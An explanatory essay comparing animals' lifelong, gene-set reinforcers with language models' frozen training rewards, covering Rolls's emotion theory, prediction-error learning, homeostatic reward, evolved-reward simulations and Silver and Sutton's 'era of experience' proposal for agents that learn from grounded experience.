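# Continual learning from grounded experience: would it give AI agents the lifelong reward that animals have?

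## Lifelong reward in animals and frozen weights in language models

Continual learning from grounded experience is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system keeps learning for as long as people use it, instead of staying fixed after training. It learns from reward, a signal that the system is designed to seek more of and that changes its later behaviour. A reward is grounded when it comes from the consequences of an action in the environment, such as a program running or a patient's blood pressure falling, rather than from a judge's opinion of the action beforehand. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn from reward.

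Developers reward most language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, during training and then freeze their weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. After release, nothing that happens to the model changes those numbers. A rat, by contrast, is born finding some things rewarding, such as sweet taste, and others punishing, such as pain, and these keep shaping what it learns until it dies. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, have proposed an "era of experience" in which AI agents would learn more as the rat does. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that such agents would be dangerous by default. Judging how close any machine comes to learning this way requires a fairly exact account of how lifelong reward works in animals.

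### Genes set the goals, learning finds the actions

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has built a theory of emotion and motivation around reward. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and a punisher as anything it will escape from or avoid. Rolls uses "reward" for the thing itself, such as sugar or warmth, while engineers use it for the number that the thing produces, so "reinforcer" is the safer word for the thing. Primary reinforcers need no learning. An animal escapes from the first painful stimulus it meets, and the first sweet taste is already rewarding. A secondary reinforcer starts out neutral and becomes rewarding or punishing by association with a primary one. For example, the sight of a fruit becomes rewarding after the animal has found that the fruit tastes sweet.

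Rolls (2023) estimates that there are on the order of 100 primary reinforcers, each with different genes behind it, and lists many candidates in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. Salt rewards an animal that is short of salt. Bitterness punishes, and is a sign of possible poison. Nest building rewards an animal that expects young, and an infant's crying punishes its parents. The list also includes solving intellectual problems and the sight of flowers, though Rolls marks the benefit of the latter as uncertain. Entries like these are closer to conjecture than to finding, and Rolls acknowledges that some entries on the list may be secondary reinforcers.

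The theory's central claim is that genes specify these goals and mostly leave the actions open. Genes can also specify responses directly. The single-celled *Euglena* moves towards light, and a chicken pecks at small grains because they may be food. But if all of an animal's behaviour worked this way, its genome would have to encode every stimulus together with its response, which would take a lot of information and leave many places for error. The animal would also be stuck with old responses when its surroundings changed. A gene that makes sweetness rewarding takes far less information, and the animal can then climb, dig, steal or buy to get the sweet thing. Rolls's test for whether an animal is working for a goal is whether the action can be arbitrary. If a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food, no fixed link between food and tail movements can explain the behaviour.

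Separating the goal from the action also speeds up learning. An animal can learn that something is good in a single trial. A monkey tastes a new object, finds it sweet, and reaches for it the next time. If the object later tastes of salt, the monkey may push it away. Learning how to get the object is slower and takes trial and error, but the animal can reuse an action it learned for a different reward. Evolution has also calibrated the various rewards to a common scale, so the animal can compare them and drink before it eats when lack of water is the greater threat.

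Animals also don't need a separate innate reward for every need. An animal that lacks a vitamin does not at first pick out the food that contains it. After it eats the food and later feels better, it associates the improvement with the taste and starts choosing that food. A few general signals from the body can therefore turn many tastes into secondary reinforcers.

This is an argument from economy, and no single experiment could settle it. Rolls (2014) also grants exceptions in *Emotion and decision-making explained*, which describes goal-directed choice as usual in primates and fixed patterns such as pecking as more common in other animals. Comparing animals with machines requires only the weaker claim that much of what an animal inherits is a set of things to seek and avoid, and that it has to learn how to seek and avoid them.

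### Emotion, reasoning and feeling

According to this theory, emotions are states that rewards and punishers cause when they arrive, stop, or fail to arrive. A reward produces something like happiness, and the threat of a punisher produces fear. When an expected reward does not come, the result is anger or frustration if the animal can still act to get it, and sadness if it cannot. Relief follows when a punisher stops. Motivation comes earlier, while the animal is still working for the outcome. The same genes underlie motivation and emotion, since whatever makes sugar worth seeking also makes it pleasant to get.

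Emotion in this sense depends on the animal still acting to get the goal. Early in training, an animal that has eaten its fill of a food will stop working for it at once. After overtraining it may keep working, because the behaviour has become a habit that the stimulus triggers directly. Rolls holds that emotion is much weaker at that stage.

Humans, and perhaps some of their relatives, have a second route to action, which is to reason through chains of "if … then" steps towards a distant end. Rolls thinks this ability evolved because long-term planning sometimes served the genes. But an animal that can plan can also make plans that don't serve them. A person may decide against having children in order to devote their life to music or medicine, or may refuse a drug because they foresee the addiction. The gene-set rewards are still present in these cases, but reasoning overrides them. Rolls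 adds that this cannot happen too often, since a lineage whose members always reasoned their way out of reproduction would end, and that a stronger reasoning system might lead to selection for stronger emotions. So even in animals whose goals were set by natural selection, selection does not fully control behaviour.

Rolls separates conscious feeling from emotional states. He suspects that feelings arise when a system thinks about its own multi-step thoughts to find and correct a faulty step, but he calls this only a hypothesis and warns against drawing practical conclusions from it. Emotional states, as he defines them, could all occur without this kind of thinking.

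When a language model is in use without any reward, no reinforcer arrives and no expected one fails to arrive, so nothing elicits the states that Rolls calls emotions. If the model writes that it is delighted, that is not evidence of an emotion on this definition. There is some room for argument, because a user's rebuke changes what the model writes for the rest of the conversation, and Rolls's more formal definition of a reinforcer requires only that a stimulus, when it depends on an action, alter the probability of that action later. One could say that a rebuke does this within a single conversation. On the other hand, even training may not satisfy the definition of emotion. In the usual set-up, the model never receives the reward as input; the training software uses it to adjust the weights after the model has finished its answer. It is hard to see what state this elicits in the model,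 in the way that a taste of juice elicits one in a monkey. Rolls also treats feeling separately, so deciding whether a model has emotions in his sense would not settle whether it feels anything.

### Learning from prediction errors

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, observes what happens and receives a reward at each step. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes the learner's aim as maximising the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.60 of its full amount.

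The learner cannot see the future, so it keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation. This is its value function. After every step it compares the estimate with what it has just found out:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. The learner then moves V(now) a fraction of the way towards the better figure, and that fraction is the learning rate. Suppose a light is followed half the time by a drop of juice worth 1, and the learner already values the light at 0.5. The error is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 when the juice comes and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 when it does not. Over many trials these errors roughly cancel, so the estimate stays near 0.5.

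The same formula explains secondary reinforcers. If the juice now follows the light every time, the light comes to be worth 1. If a tone is then played before the light, with γ at 0.9, the first tone produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, although no juice has arrived yet. The tone begins to acquire value from the light, which acquired its value from the juice. Neither the tone nor the light would keep its value without an unconditional reward at the end of the chain.

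If the juice stops, the light gradually loses its learned value, a process psychologists call extinction. Suppose the light has a value of 1 and nothing of value follows it. Each trial without juice gives an error of 0 + 0 − V, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the value falls by a tenth of itself each time, to 0.9, then 0.81, and about 0.35 after ten trials. The juice is as rewarding as ever. Only the learner's estimate of the reward that follows the light has changed, because the learner still registers whether rewards arrive.

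With frozen weights, the value stays at 1 no matter how many trials there are. Any part of the system that computes errors could keep computing them, but they would not change the weights.

Decent evidence supports the formula as a description of brains, but some evidence conflicts with it. Many dopamine neurons fire as if they signalled the error, and Rolls accepts that they play a role in the slow learning of habits. But he notes that many dopamine neurons respond to aversive, novel or alerting events, which they should not do if they signalled only reward error. Monkeys and people can also reverse a learned preference after a single disappointment, apparently by switching a rule, which is much faster than the gradual decline over ten trials calculated above. The formula describes the simplest kind of lifelong learning and leaves out better kinds, such as this rule switching.

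### Reward from the needs of the body

So far r has simply arrived from outside. Something has to produce it, and the rule that turns events into rewards is the reward function. In an AI system it is a piece of code or a trained network. For animals, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule based on the body's own balance. Each regulated quantity, such as water, glucose or temperature, has a set point. Drive is the distance of the body from its set points, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

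r = D(before) − D(after)

If an animal's set point for water is 10, a drink that takes it from 4 to 7 shrinks the gap from 6 to 3 and gives a reward of +3. The same drink takes a nearly sated animal from 9 to 12, which widens the gap from 1 to 2 and gives a reward of −1. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the rule to salt and reaches the same result, a negative reward for any intake beyond the set point.

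In the full version, Keramati and Gutkin raise each gap to a power n, add the results, and take the m-th root of the sum, with n greater than m and both greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drink from 4 to 7 is worth 36 − 9 = 27, while the same three units are worth 45 to a thirstier animal that starts at 1. If the first animal is also hungry, with a gap of 6 on food, the value of the drink falls from 27 to about 14, because hunger now makes up much of the total drive and water doesn't reduce it. This agrees with experiments in which one strong need suppresses interest in satisfying other needs.

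Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, for an animal that discounts the future, the policy that collects the most reward is the one that keeps the body closest to its set points. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a route through near-starvation would score as well as a comfortable one with the same end point. An animal that discounts gives more weight to the near future, so it gets back to balance quickly and stays there.

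The rule also covers anticipation. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. This response weakened after several more cues without ethanol.

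Rolls rejects the idea that reward comes from reducing a drive. A tiny taste of food is rewarding to a monkey, a rat or a person, but food placed directly in the stomach isn't rewarding until the stomach is nearly full. People fed that way report little pleasure, even as their hunger subsides. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain cannot wait for digestion, so it computes the reward immediately, using taste and smell to estimate the food's effects. Food that bypasses the mouth can't be tasted or smelled, so the estimate is zero. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a new key for water. The animals started pecking it when the water came by mouth, and stopped as their thirst went away, but they never started when the water went straight into the stomach.

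The reply preserves the model but brings it much closer to Rolls's view, because taste now provides the immediate reward. An animal's innate reward is therefore a proxy for what its body needs, and the proxy can be wrong. For example, animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. To account for overeating of very fatty or sugary food, Keramati and Gutkin have to add a constant bonus for palatability that does not depend on the set point, and the simulated animal then settles above that point. Their proof that reward-seeking keeps the body in balance holds only while the estimate is unbiased.

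### How a language model gets its rewards, and why they stop

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Its training normally begins with pretraining, during which the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and software adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. The network learns grammar, facts and much else this way. Pretraining involves no actions with consequences and no reward in the sense used here, only a measure of how far off each prediction was.

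Developers introduce reward after pretraining. In training from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. These rewards are predictions of people's opinions. Another kind of training uses tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Success might earn 1 and failure 0. This is nearer to grounded reward because the code actually runs or fails to run, though usually in a small environment that the developer has prepared.

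After training, the developer freezes a version of the model, tests it and releases it. Millions of people then use copies of the same weights, which don't change as the model answers. The model can still adapt within a conversation, because everything said so far is part of its input, and some products save notes that they feed back in later. Suppose a coding model has learned to call a function that a newer version of a software library has removed. It makes the call, gets an error message and tries something else. In a new conversation without saved notes, it may well make the same call again, whereas an animal would have lowered its estimate of the action's reward with each failure.

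The rewards stop for several reasons. Most questions that users ask a model have no answer key, so outside the training environment there is often nothing to compute a reward from. All users share one set of weights, so training on one user's bad data would affect everyone else. Neural networks also tend to lose some of what they knew when they train on new material. Training takes more memory and computing power than running the model. Safety tests apply to the version tested, so their results would no longer apply to a model that changed every night. Developers do collect records from use and train later versions on them, but for an ordinary model this happens in batches, away from the user, and produces another frozen release.

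### Five features of the animal arrangement

Taken together, the biology gives five marks against which one can check a machine.

1. A process outside the individual, evolution in the case of animals, sets the reinforcers before its life begins.
2. The reinforcers act throughout life and drive learning for as long as it lasts.
3. Consequences in the body or the world trigger them.
4. They are many and separate, and their strength depends on the state of the body.
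5. The learner's ordinary learning cannot rewrite them.

The second feature is that reinforcers persist, but their value can still change. Someone who has eaten their fill of one dish may rate its pleasantness at zero and still want the next. A small amount of food can have the opposite effect. Rolls (2019), in *Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making*, describes the "salted nut" effect, in which a first taste makes the food more rewarding for a while and so keeps the animal from running back and forth between food and water. Over longer periods, sexual rewards that meant little in childhood become strong at puberty. Throughout these changes, the animal keeps the mechanism that determines what is rewarding, given the state of its body.

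The fifth feature is the least clear-cut because, as Rolls notes, learning can rescale the value genes give to a reward. For example, an animal can come to loathe a taste that preceded sickness. In an experiment Rolls describes, people found the same cheesy odour more pleasant when it was labelled "Cheddar cheese" than when it was labelled "Body odor", and the brain regions that represent reward showed matching differences. Experience can therefore strengthen or weaken particular rewards, but it does not seem able to replace the reward system itself. Nobody learns to stop finding pain punishing in the way that one unlearns the value of a light that no longer brings juice.

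An ordinary frozen language model has the first feature in a loose sense, since its developers choose the rewards before it is put to use. It lacks the second entirely. It has the third only in part and only during training, on tasks that a program can check. It mostly lacks the fourth, because although developers may combine several scores in training, the model has no body whose condition would make one score matter more today than yesterday. The fifth normally holds during training, when the code or network that computes the reward lies outside the weights being trained, but it no longer applies after release.

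## Simulated agents whose reward function evolved

Some programs far simpler than a language model have more of these five features. In the programs most like animals, each simulated agent inherits a rule for judging how well things are going and learns from it until it dies, while evolution shapes the rule across generations. Ackley and Littman (1992) built the classic example in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. They gave their agents no task or score because they wanted to know whether learning could work with natural selection as its only feedback.

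### Two networks, one of them fixed for life

The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls they can bump into. An agent senses what is nearby and how much energy it has, and it moves one square at each step. It dies if its energy runs out or a carnivore catches it. Once it has enough energy, it can reproduce by copying its genome with some mutations or by mixing its genome with a nearby agent's. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, point out that the simulation contains no formula for how good a genome is. A genome becomes common if the agents carrying it survive and reproduce.

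Each genome specifies two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the agent senses and puts out one number for how good the situation is, and its weights stay the same from birth to death. The action network takes in the same information and chooses a move. The genome sets only its starting weights, which learning then adjusts throughout the agent's life. The reward for a move is the change in the evaluation:

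r = evaluation(now) − evaluation(before)

Suppose an agent has inherited weights that make its evaluation higher when it is near plants. When it steps north toward a plant, the evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The reward is this increase, +0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to step north the next time it senses the same surroundings. A step away from the plant would lower the evaluation and become less likely. Keramati and Gutkin's rule for drive has the same form, but they chose what goes into the drive, while evolution determines what goes into the evaluation here.

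Ackley and Littman's simulation differs from biology in one respect. An animal has to learn that the sight of a fruit is rewarding, but the simulated agents' genomes can attach value directly to being near food. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) therefore describes the simulation as one that evolves secondary rewards.

### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one. They also ran two controls, one with fixed random weights and one whose agents wandered at random. The measure was roughly the time until a population died out. According to Mitchell and Forrest, the populations with both abilities lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone did much worse.

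The original chapter gives few of its settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation with public code for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times and stopped every run at 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival (steps) | Runs still going at 2,000 steps |
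|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

As in the original, agents with both evolution and learning did best and agents with learning alone came second, but adding evolution to learning gained only about 6%. The learning-only agents had no inheritance, so selection could not improve their evaluation networks from one generation to the next, yet they did almost as well without evolved goals. Oddly, the populations with evolution alone died out sooner than the ones that wandered at random. The limit of 2,000 steps allowed few generations, so these runs are a weak test of what evolved goals can do.

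Changing the design of the learner made a bigger difference. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried agents that used short lists of rules instead of the neural networks, where each rule pairs a condition with preferred moves. These agents survived for 1,277 steps on average with both learning and evolution, and for 1,149 with learning alone, which was still longer than the neural agents survived with both.

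### Goals that decay behind good behaviour

Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population for millions of steps, far beyond the original time limit. A gene that matters for survival varies little across a population, because agents with a bad copy leave few offspring, while a gene that makes no difference collects mutations. In early generations, the genes for valuing nearness to food hardly varied, while the genes for the starting weights of the action network varied more. The agents still had to learn to approach food, and they needed the right goal to learn it. Later the pattern reversed. Agents were now born with a tendency to approach food, and the genes for valuing food began to vary.

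A behaviour that every generation has to learn can gradually become inborn, even though parents do not pass on what they learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Mitchell and Forrest explain it with an earlier model by Hinton and Nowlan, in which each individual has 20 connections and only one of about a million possible settings is useful. Genes fix some connections, and the individual can make up to 1,000 random guesses in its lifetime to learn the rest. An individual with ten connections set correctly and ten left open has 1,024 combinations to try, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one. One with only five left open has 32 combinations, so it will almost certainly succeed early and have more offspring. Evolution can then gradually fix the remaining connections. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs without learning, evolution never found the right setting.

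Once the behaviour is inborn, the agent depends less on the goal that used to teach it. Ackley and Littman called the result shielding, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe as a well-adapted action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection. For example, an agent might be born approaching plants but have an evaluation network that scores nearness to plants as bad. Each approach earns it a negative reward, and learning slowly weakens the habit. If the agent reproduces before the habit is gone, its offspring inherit the faulty goal along with the good behaviour.

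An agent that lived much longer than its ancestors could therefore unlearn what had kept them alive. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and Mitchell and Forrest cautioned in 1993 that no one had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in these runs or measured its strength. But the mechanism requires very little to work, and it is a reason not to infer good innate goals from good behaviour. The behaviour may have another source, in which case more learning could make it worse.

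### A formula for the best reward function

Ackley and Littman's simulation let survival sort the goals, without any definition of a good one. Singh and colleagues supplied a definition. They begin with a fitness function F, which takes the complete history of an agent's life and gives it a score. The agent never receives this score. It learns from a separate reward function r, and the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

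best r = argmax over r of average F(h(A, r, M))

Here A is the learner, M is an environment drawn at random from those the agent might be born into, and h is the history that results when A learns from r in M. "Argmax" means the r that makes the average largest, where the average is over both environments and chance events within each lifetime.

Suppose there are two equally common environments. One reward function gives a fitness of 90 in the first and 10 in the second, and another gives 60 in both. The second reward function is selected because its average fitness is higher, 60 against 50, although it is worse for an agent born in the first environment. Learning during life can make up some of the difference. On this account, the innate reward should capture what stays the same across environments, and the learned value function should capture the details of the agent's own environment.

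The formula also includes the learner A, so a reward function that suits one learner may be a poor choice for another in the same world.

### Why the best reward function rewards drinking

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one lifetime to the next. An agent that eats is not hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

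The agents learned for 75,000 steps without a break, using a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one they found was this:

| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Reward per step |
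|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The two hungry states, thirsty and not thirsty, count equally toward fitness, but the reward is 0.04 lower per step in the thirsty one. After a drink, the agent goes about ten steps on average before it is thirsty again, so if it is still hungry, drinking avoids about 0.4 in penalties. It can learn this the first time it drinks.

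An agent whose reward depends only on hunger has a harder time learning that water is useful, because its first drink doesn't change the reward. To find out, it has to reach the food and eat before thirst returns. Two corners on the same side of the grid are five moves apart, so even an agent that walked straight there with no barriers in the way would still be able to eat on arrival only a little more than half the time. When it does eat, this simple form of Q-learning updates only the estimate for the latest action, so it takes many trips for the value of the meal to affect the estimate for drinking.

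Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent did not eat often enough.

In another experiment, the food was inside two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01 per step) than for a closed one (−0.05). Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared. Agents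 with a reward based only on fitness had to start learning about boxes at that point.

Singh and colleagues compare the agents' liking for boxes to play and curiosity, which animals seem to find rewarding in themselves. A learned liking would have faded during 10,000 steps without food, just as the response to a light fades when the light no longer brings juice. The agents' liking persisted because the reward was innate.

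### Limited learners need different rewards

An agent can get more of something, such as fitness, if its reward function also rewards something else. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a dissertation supervised by Singh and Lewis, Sorg (2011) attributes this to the learner's limits. A learner with unlimited time and computing power would get as much reward as possible, so a designer could do no better than make the reward equal to fitness. Real learners may have a short life, senses that miss something important, or too little computing power to plan far ahead. A different reward can make up for some of these weaknesses, so it can help to guide the agent with a different function from the one used to judge it.

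In the food-and-water experiment, Q-learning would eventually find the best behaviour for a hunger-only reward, but it can't do so reliably in 75,000 steps. The penalty for thirst guides the agent, so it has less searching to do.

Some of the benefit depends on even smaller details of the learner. Singh and colleagues found that the simplest fitness-based reward, which is positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. They suspect the cause was the agent's starting estimates of each action's value, which were all close to zero. When a step carries a small penalty, the estimate for the action just taken falls below those for untried actions, and the agent tries something new. With a reward of zero, the estimate doesn't fall, so the agent has less reason to explore. The small penalties would not have helped in this way if the agent had started with very pessimistic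 estimates.

A hint that helps an agent while it is a weak learner may therefore mislead it once it becomes a stronger one. The stronger agent could have found the real goal by itself, but will instead get very good at following the hint.

The dependence on the learner is only partial, though. In 2020, Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, including Singh and David Silver, replaced the exhaustive search with a method that trains a neural network to serve as the reward function. The method adjusts the network over many simulated lifetimes, according to how well the agents that learned from it did. Some of the resulting rewards encouraged agents to explore early in life and later use what they had found. They also remained useful for other kinds of learner, and when the effects of actions changed. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a reward function captures what to achieve and leaves open how,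 much as Rolls argues that genes do. Silver and Sutton cite this line of work in their later proposal to let user feedback adjust an agent's reward function.

### A proxy for past environments

In all of these systems, the agent is built to seek something different from what the process that shaped it selected for. For an engineer, fitness corresponds to the agent's purpose. A well-chosen reward function serves that purpose in the environments the search covered, but may not in others.

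In the table of rewards for food and water, for example, the best function gives 1.0 for being full and thirsty but only 0.5 for being full and not thirsty, although fitness counts them the same. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so it is full and thirsty only if thirst happens to return right after a meal. This is rare, so that number probably had little effect on which function the search chose. But if the agent moved to a world where it could eat while thirsty, it would get twice as much innate reward for being full while thirsty and would learn to avoid water. If long thirst slowly damaged its body in that world, more learning would only make it better at avoiding water, because the reward function doesn't include the damage.

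This resembles what safety researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner comes to pursue something that coincided with reward in the past. Here the mismatch is present from birth, before any learning.

Evolution corrects such errors by letting lineages die out, and the simulations do it by running many lives. Giving each of the 3,240 reward functions a single life of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, on a grid of only 36 squares, and the experimenters needed many lives for each. An agent that works in hospitals or offices would need either a simulation realistic enough to replace real experience or a great many real failures. The designer would also have to define F, the fitness function. Singh and colleagues could count meals, but there is no agreed formula for a life well spent as a medical assistant, so the designer would still have to specify the aim, in the fitness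 function instead of the reward function.

One possible remedy is to let the reward function change during the agent's life. Bailey (2025) pursues this in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, on the grounds that fixed reward functions can limit how far agents adapt. It could help the thirsty agent, provided there were a way to judge which changes were improvements. The criterion used to judge them would then become the standard that matters, and it could be wrong too. Other researchers have stayed closer to the original design. Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues present the *Ecotwin* simulator in *The Ecosystem Path to General AI*. Its animals have one network for hard-wired reflexes and a separate "happiness network" that takes in sensory data.

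### How the simulations compare with animals

Ackley and Littman's agents fully share the first two features of the animal arrangement. Evolution sets their goals before birth, and those goals drive learning until death. Singh and colleagues' agents also have both features, although their rewards came from a computer search and the experimenters defined fitness.

Both cases also have the third feature, reward from consequences in the body or the world, though only within the simulation. Ackley and Littman's agents fit it less closely. They are rewarded when they judge, from a distance, that their situation has improved, so they can get some reward by walking towards a plant they never reach.

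The simulations fall well short of animals on the fourth feature, since animals have perhaps a hundred separate reinforcers. Singh and colleagues' reward depends on the state of the body, but only through hunger and thirst in one experiment and hunger in the other. Ackley and Littman's agents sense their own energy, but their evaluation network has a single layer, which adds up the separate contributions of its inputs. Low energy can lower the total, but it can do little to make a nearby plant count for more, whereas hunger makes food count for more to an animal.

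The fifth feature holds completely. Learning changes the action network or the table of estimates, but not the reward function. The agents can only move and, in Singh and colleagues' experiments, eat, drink or open a box, so they cannot alter the code that computes their reward.

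## Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn from experience

Ackley and Littman's agents learned from reward until they died, but they lived on a small grid where success meant staying alive. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes agents that would also learn continuously, but in the real world, on tasks such as health advice and materials research. The essay appeared in April 2025 as a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book. Sutton published the standard method of learning from prediction errors in 1988, and Silver was a key contributor to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players.

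### Why human data might set a ceiling

Silver and Sutton accept that training on human text has given language models a very wide range of abilities, from writing poetry to diagnosing medical problems, but they doubt that imitating humans can take a system far past human ability. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have used up or will soon use up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and progress from imitation alone is slowing. Human data also doesn't contain theorems that nobody has thought of. Developers could generate artificial training data with a fixed procedure, but a model that kept improving would outgrow it. An agent that learns from experience gets harder material as it grows stronger, because it attempts harder things.

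Human judges also limit what a model can learn. If a model suggests an experiment that would work but looks foolish to the expert judging it, the model gets a low score and learns not to make such suggestions. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these stages by making hypotheses and testing them, which an agent that only imitates people cannot do.

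This second limit is probably less strict than they suggest. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced; for example, they may be able to follow a proof they could never have found. A model that combines what thousands of specialists know could also outdo each of them without any experience of its own. According to The Decoder's early 2026 news report *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to improve a great deal. Progress since the essay appeared doesn't settle the matter, because it has come partly from rewarding language models for answers that a program can check. Silver and Sutton cite an early model of this kind, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that their era may already have begun.

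### AlphaProof and the open world

Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that other software can check every step. They say AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs written by human mathematicians, then produced 100 million more by trial and error with the checking software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and did better than systems that relied more on human data.

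AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn things its human examples did not contain, but it is much weaker evidence that agents can do the same in hospitals and offices. AlphaProof has three advantages that a health adviser lacks. A proof checker reliably judges every attempt. The program can retry a problem as often as needed, because a failed proof harms nobody. The rules of logic also stay the same between attempts.

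Such an agent would also learn far more slowly. Suppose a health adviser observes one outcome a day. It would need about 270,000 years to collect 100 million outcomes from a single user. A million users could supply them in 100 days, but users differ, and an agent meant to suit one person would have only 365 outcomes from that person after a year. It would have to start with a lot of knowledge from human text or other users, and then learn quickly from very few outcomes.

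Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open problems with many vague ones. They expect the field to need new methods, including practical ways of exploring in the real world. They still think that the technology of 2025, with suitable algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation.

### Streams, actions and plans

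Each agent would have its own stream of experience, a continuous sequence of actions and observations lasting months or years. A chatbot's conversations are mostly short and separate, and it aims only to answer the current question. Silver and Sutton imagine a health agent that would track a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices for many months and adjust its advice to long-term trends. They also describe a language tutor that adapts to one student over years, and a science agent that looks for new materials by running simulations and suggesting experiments.

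Such an agent would sometimes have to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which makes the discount factor γ important. If the agent takes one step a day and γ is 0.95, an improvement in the user's health 180 days away counts for about 0.0001 of its full value, so the agent would practically ignore it. For the improvement to count for half its full value, γ would have to be about 0.996. Silver and Sutton don't propose a value for γ, but their examples only make sense if it is close to 1.

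In a footnote, Silver and Sutton also allow an agent to adapt by any means, whether by changing its network's weights or by using feedback that stays in its input. A language model with frozen weights and a long enough memory could therefore qualify in principle. This makes the proposal less of a break with existing products than the talk of a new era suggests.

The agents would also have more ways to act. Language models began by exchanging text with people, while animals communicate with the same muscles and senses they use for everything else. Silver and Sutton want agents to operate computers, run code, point telescopes and control laboratory robots, and to observe the results directly. When they wrote, coding models were already learning from running their own programs, and the first agents that could use a computer through its ordinary interface were just appearing.

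To plan, the agent could learn a world model, which predicts what its actions will cause. For example, a health assistant might be deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model would predict the user's heart rate, sleep and replies after each recommendation, along with the reward, and the assistant would choose the better one. When a prediction was wrong, the agent would correct the model. Silver and Sutton present world models as one possible way to ground an agent's reasoning in facts, although The Decoder puts them at the centre of the vision.

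### Rewards that come from consequences

Silver and Sutton want an agent's reward to measure the effects of its actions instead of an expert's opinion of them. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and a language tutor's reward could come from exam results. An agent working to reduce global warming could use measurements of carbon dioxide, and one looking for a stronger material could use the material's simulated tensile strength.

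A human opinion can also be a grounded reward if it comes after the consequences of an action. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Similarly, users could report how tired they felt after exercise, or how much a headache hurt after they took the medicine an assistant had recommended.

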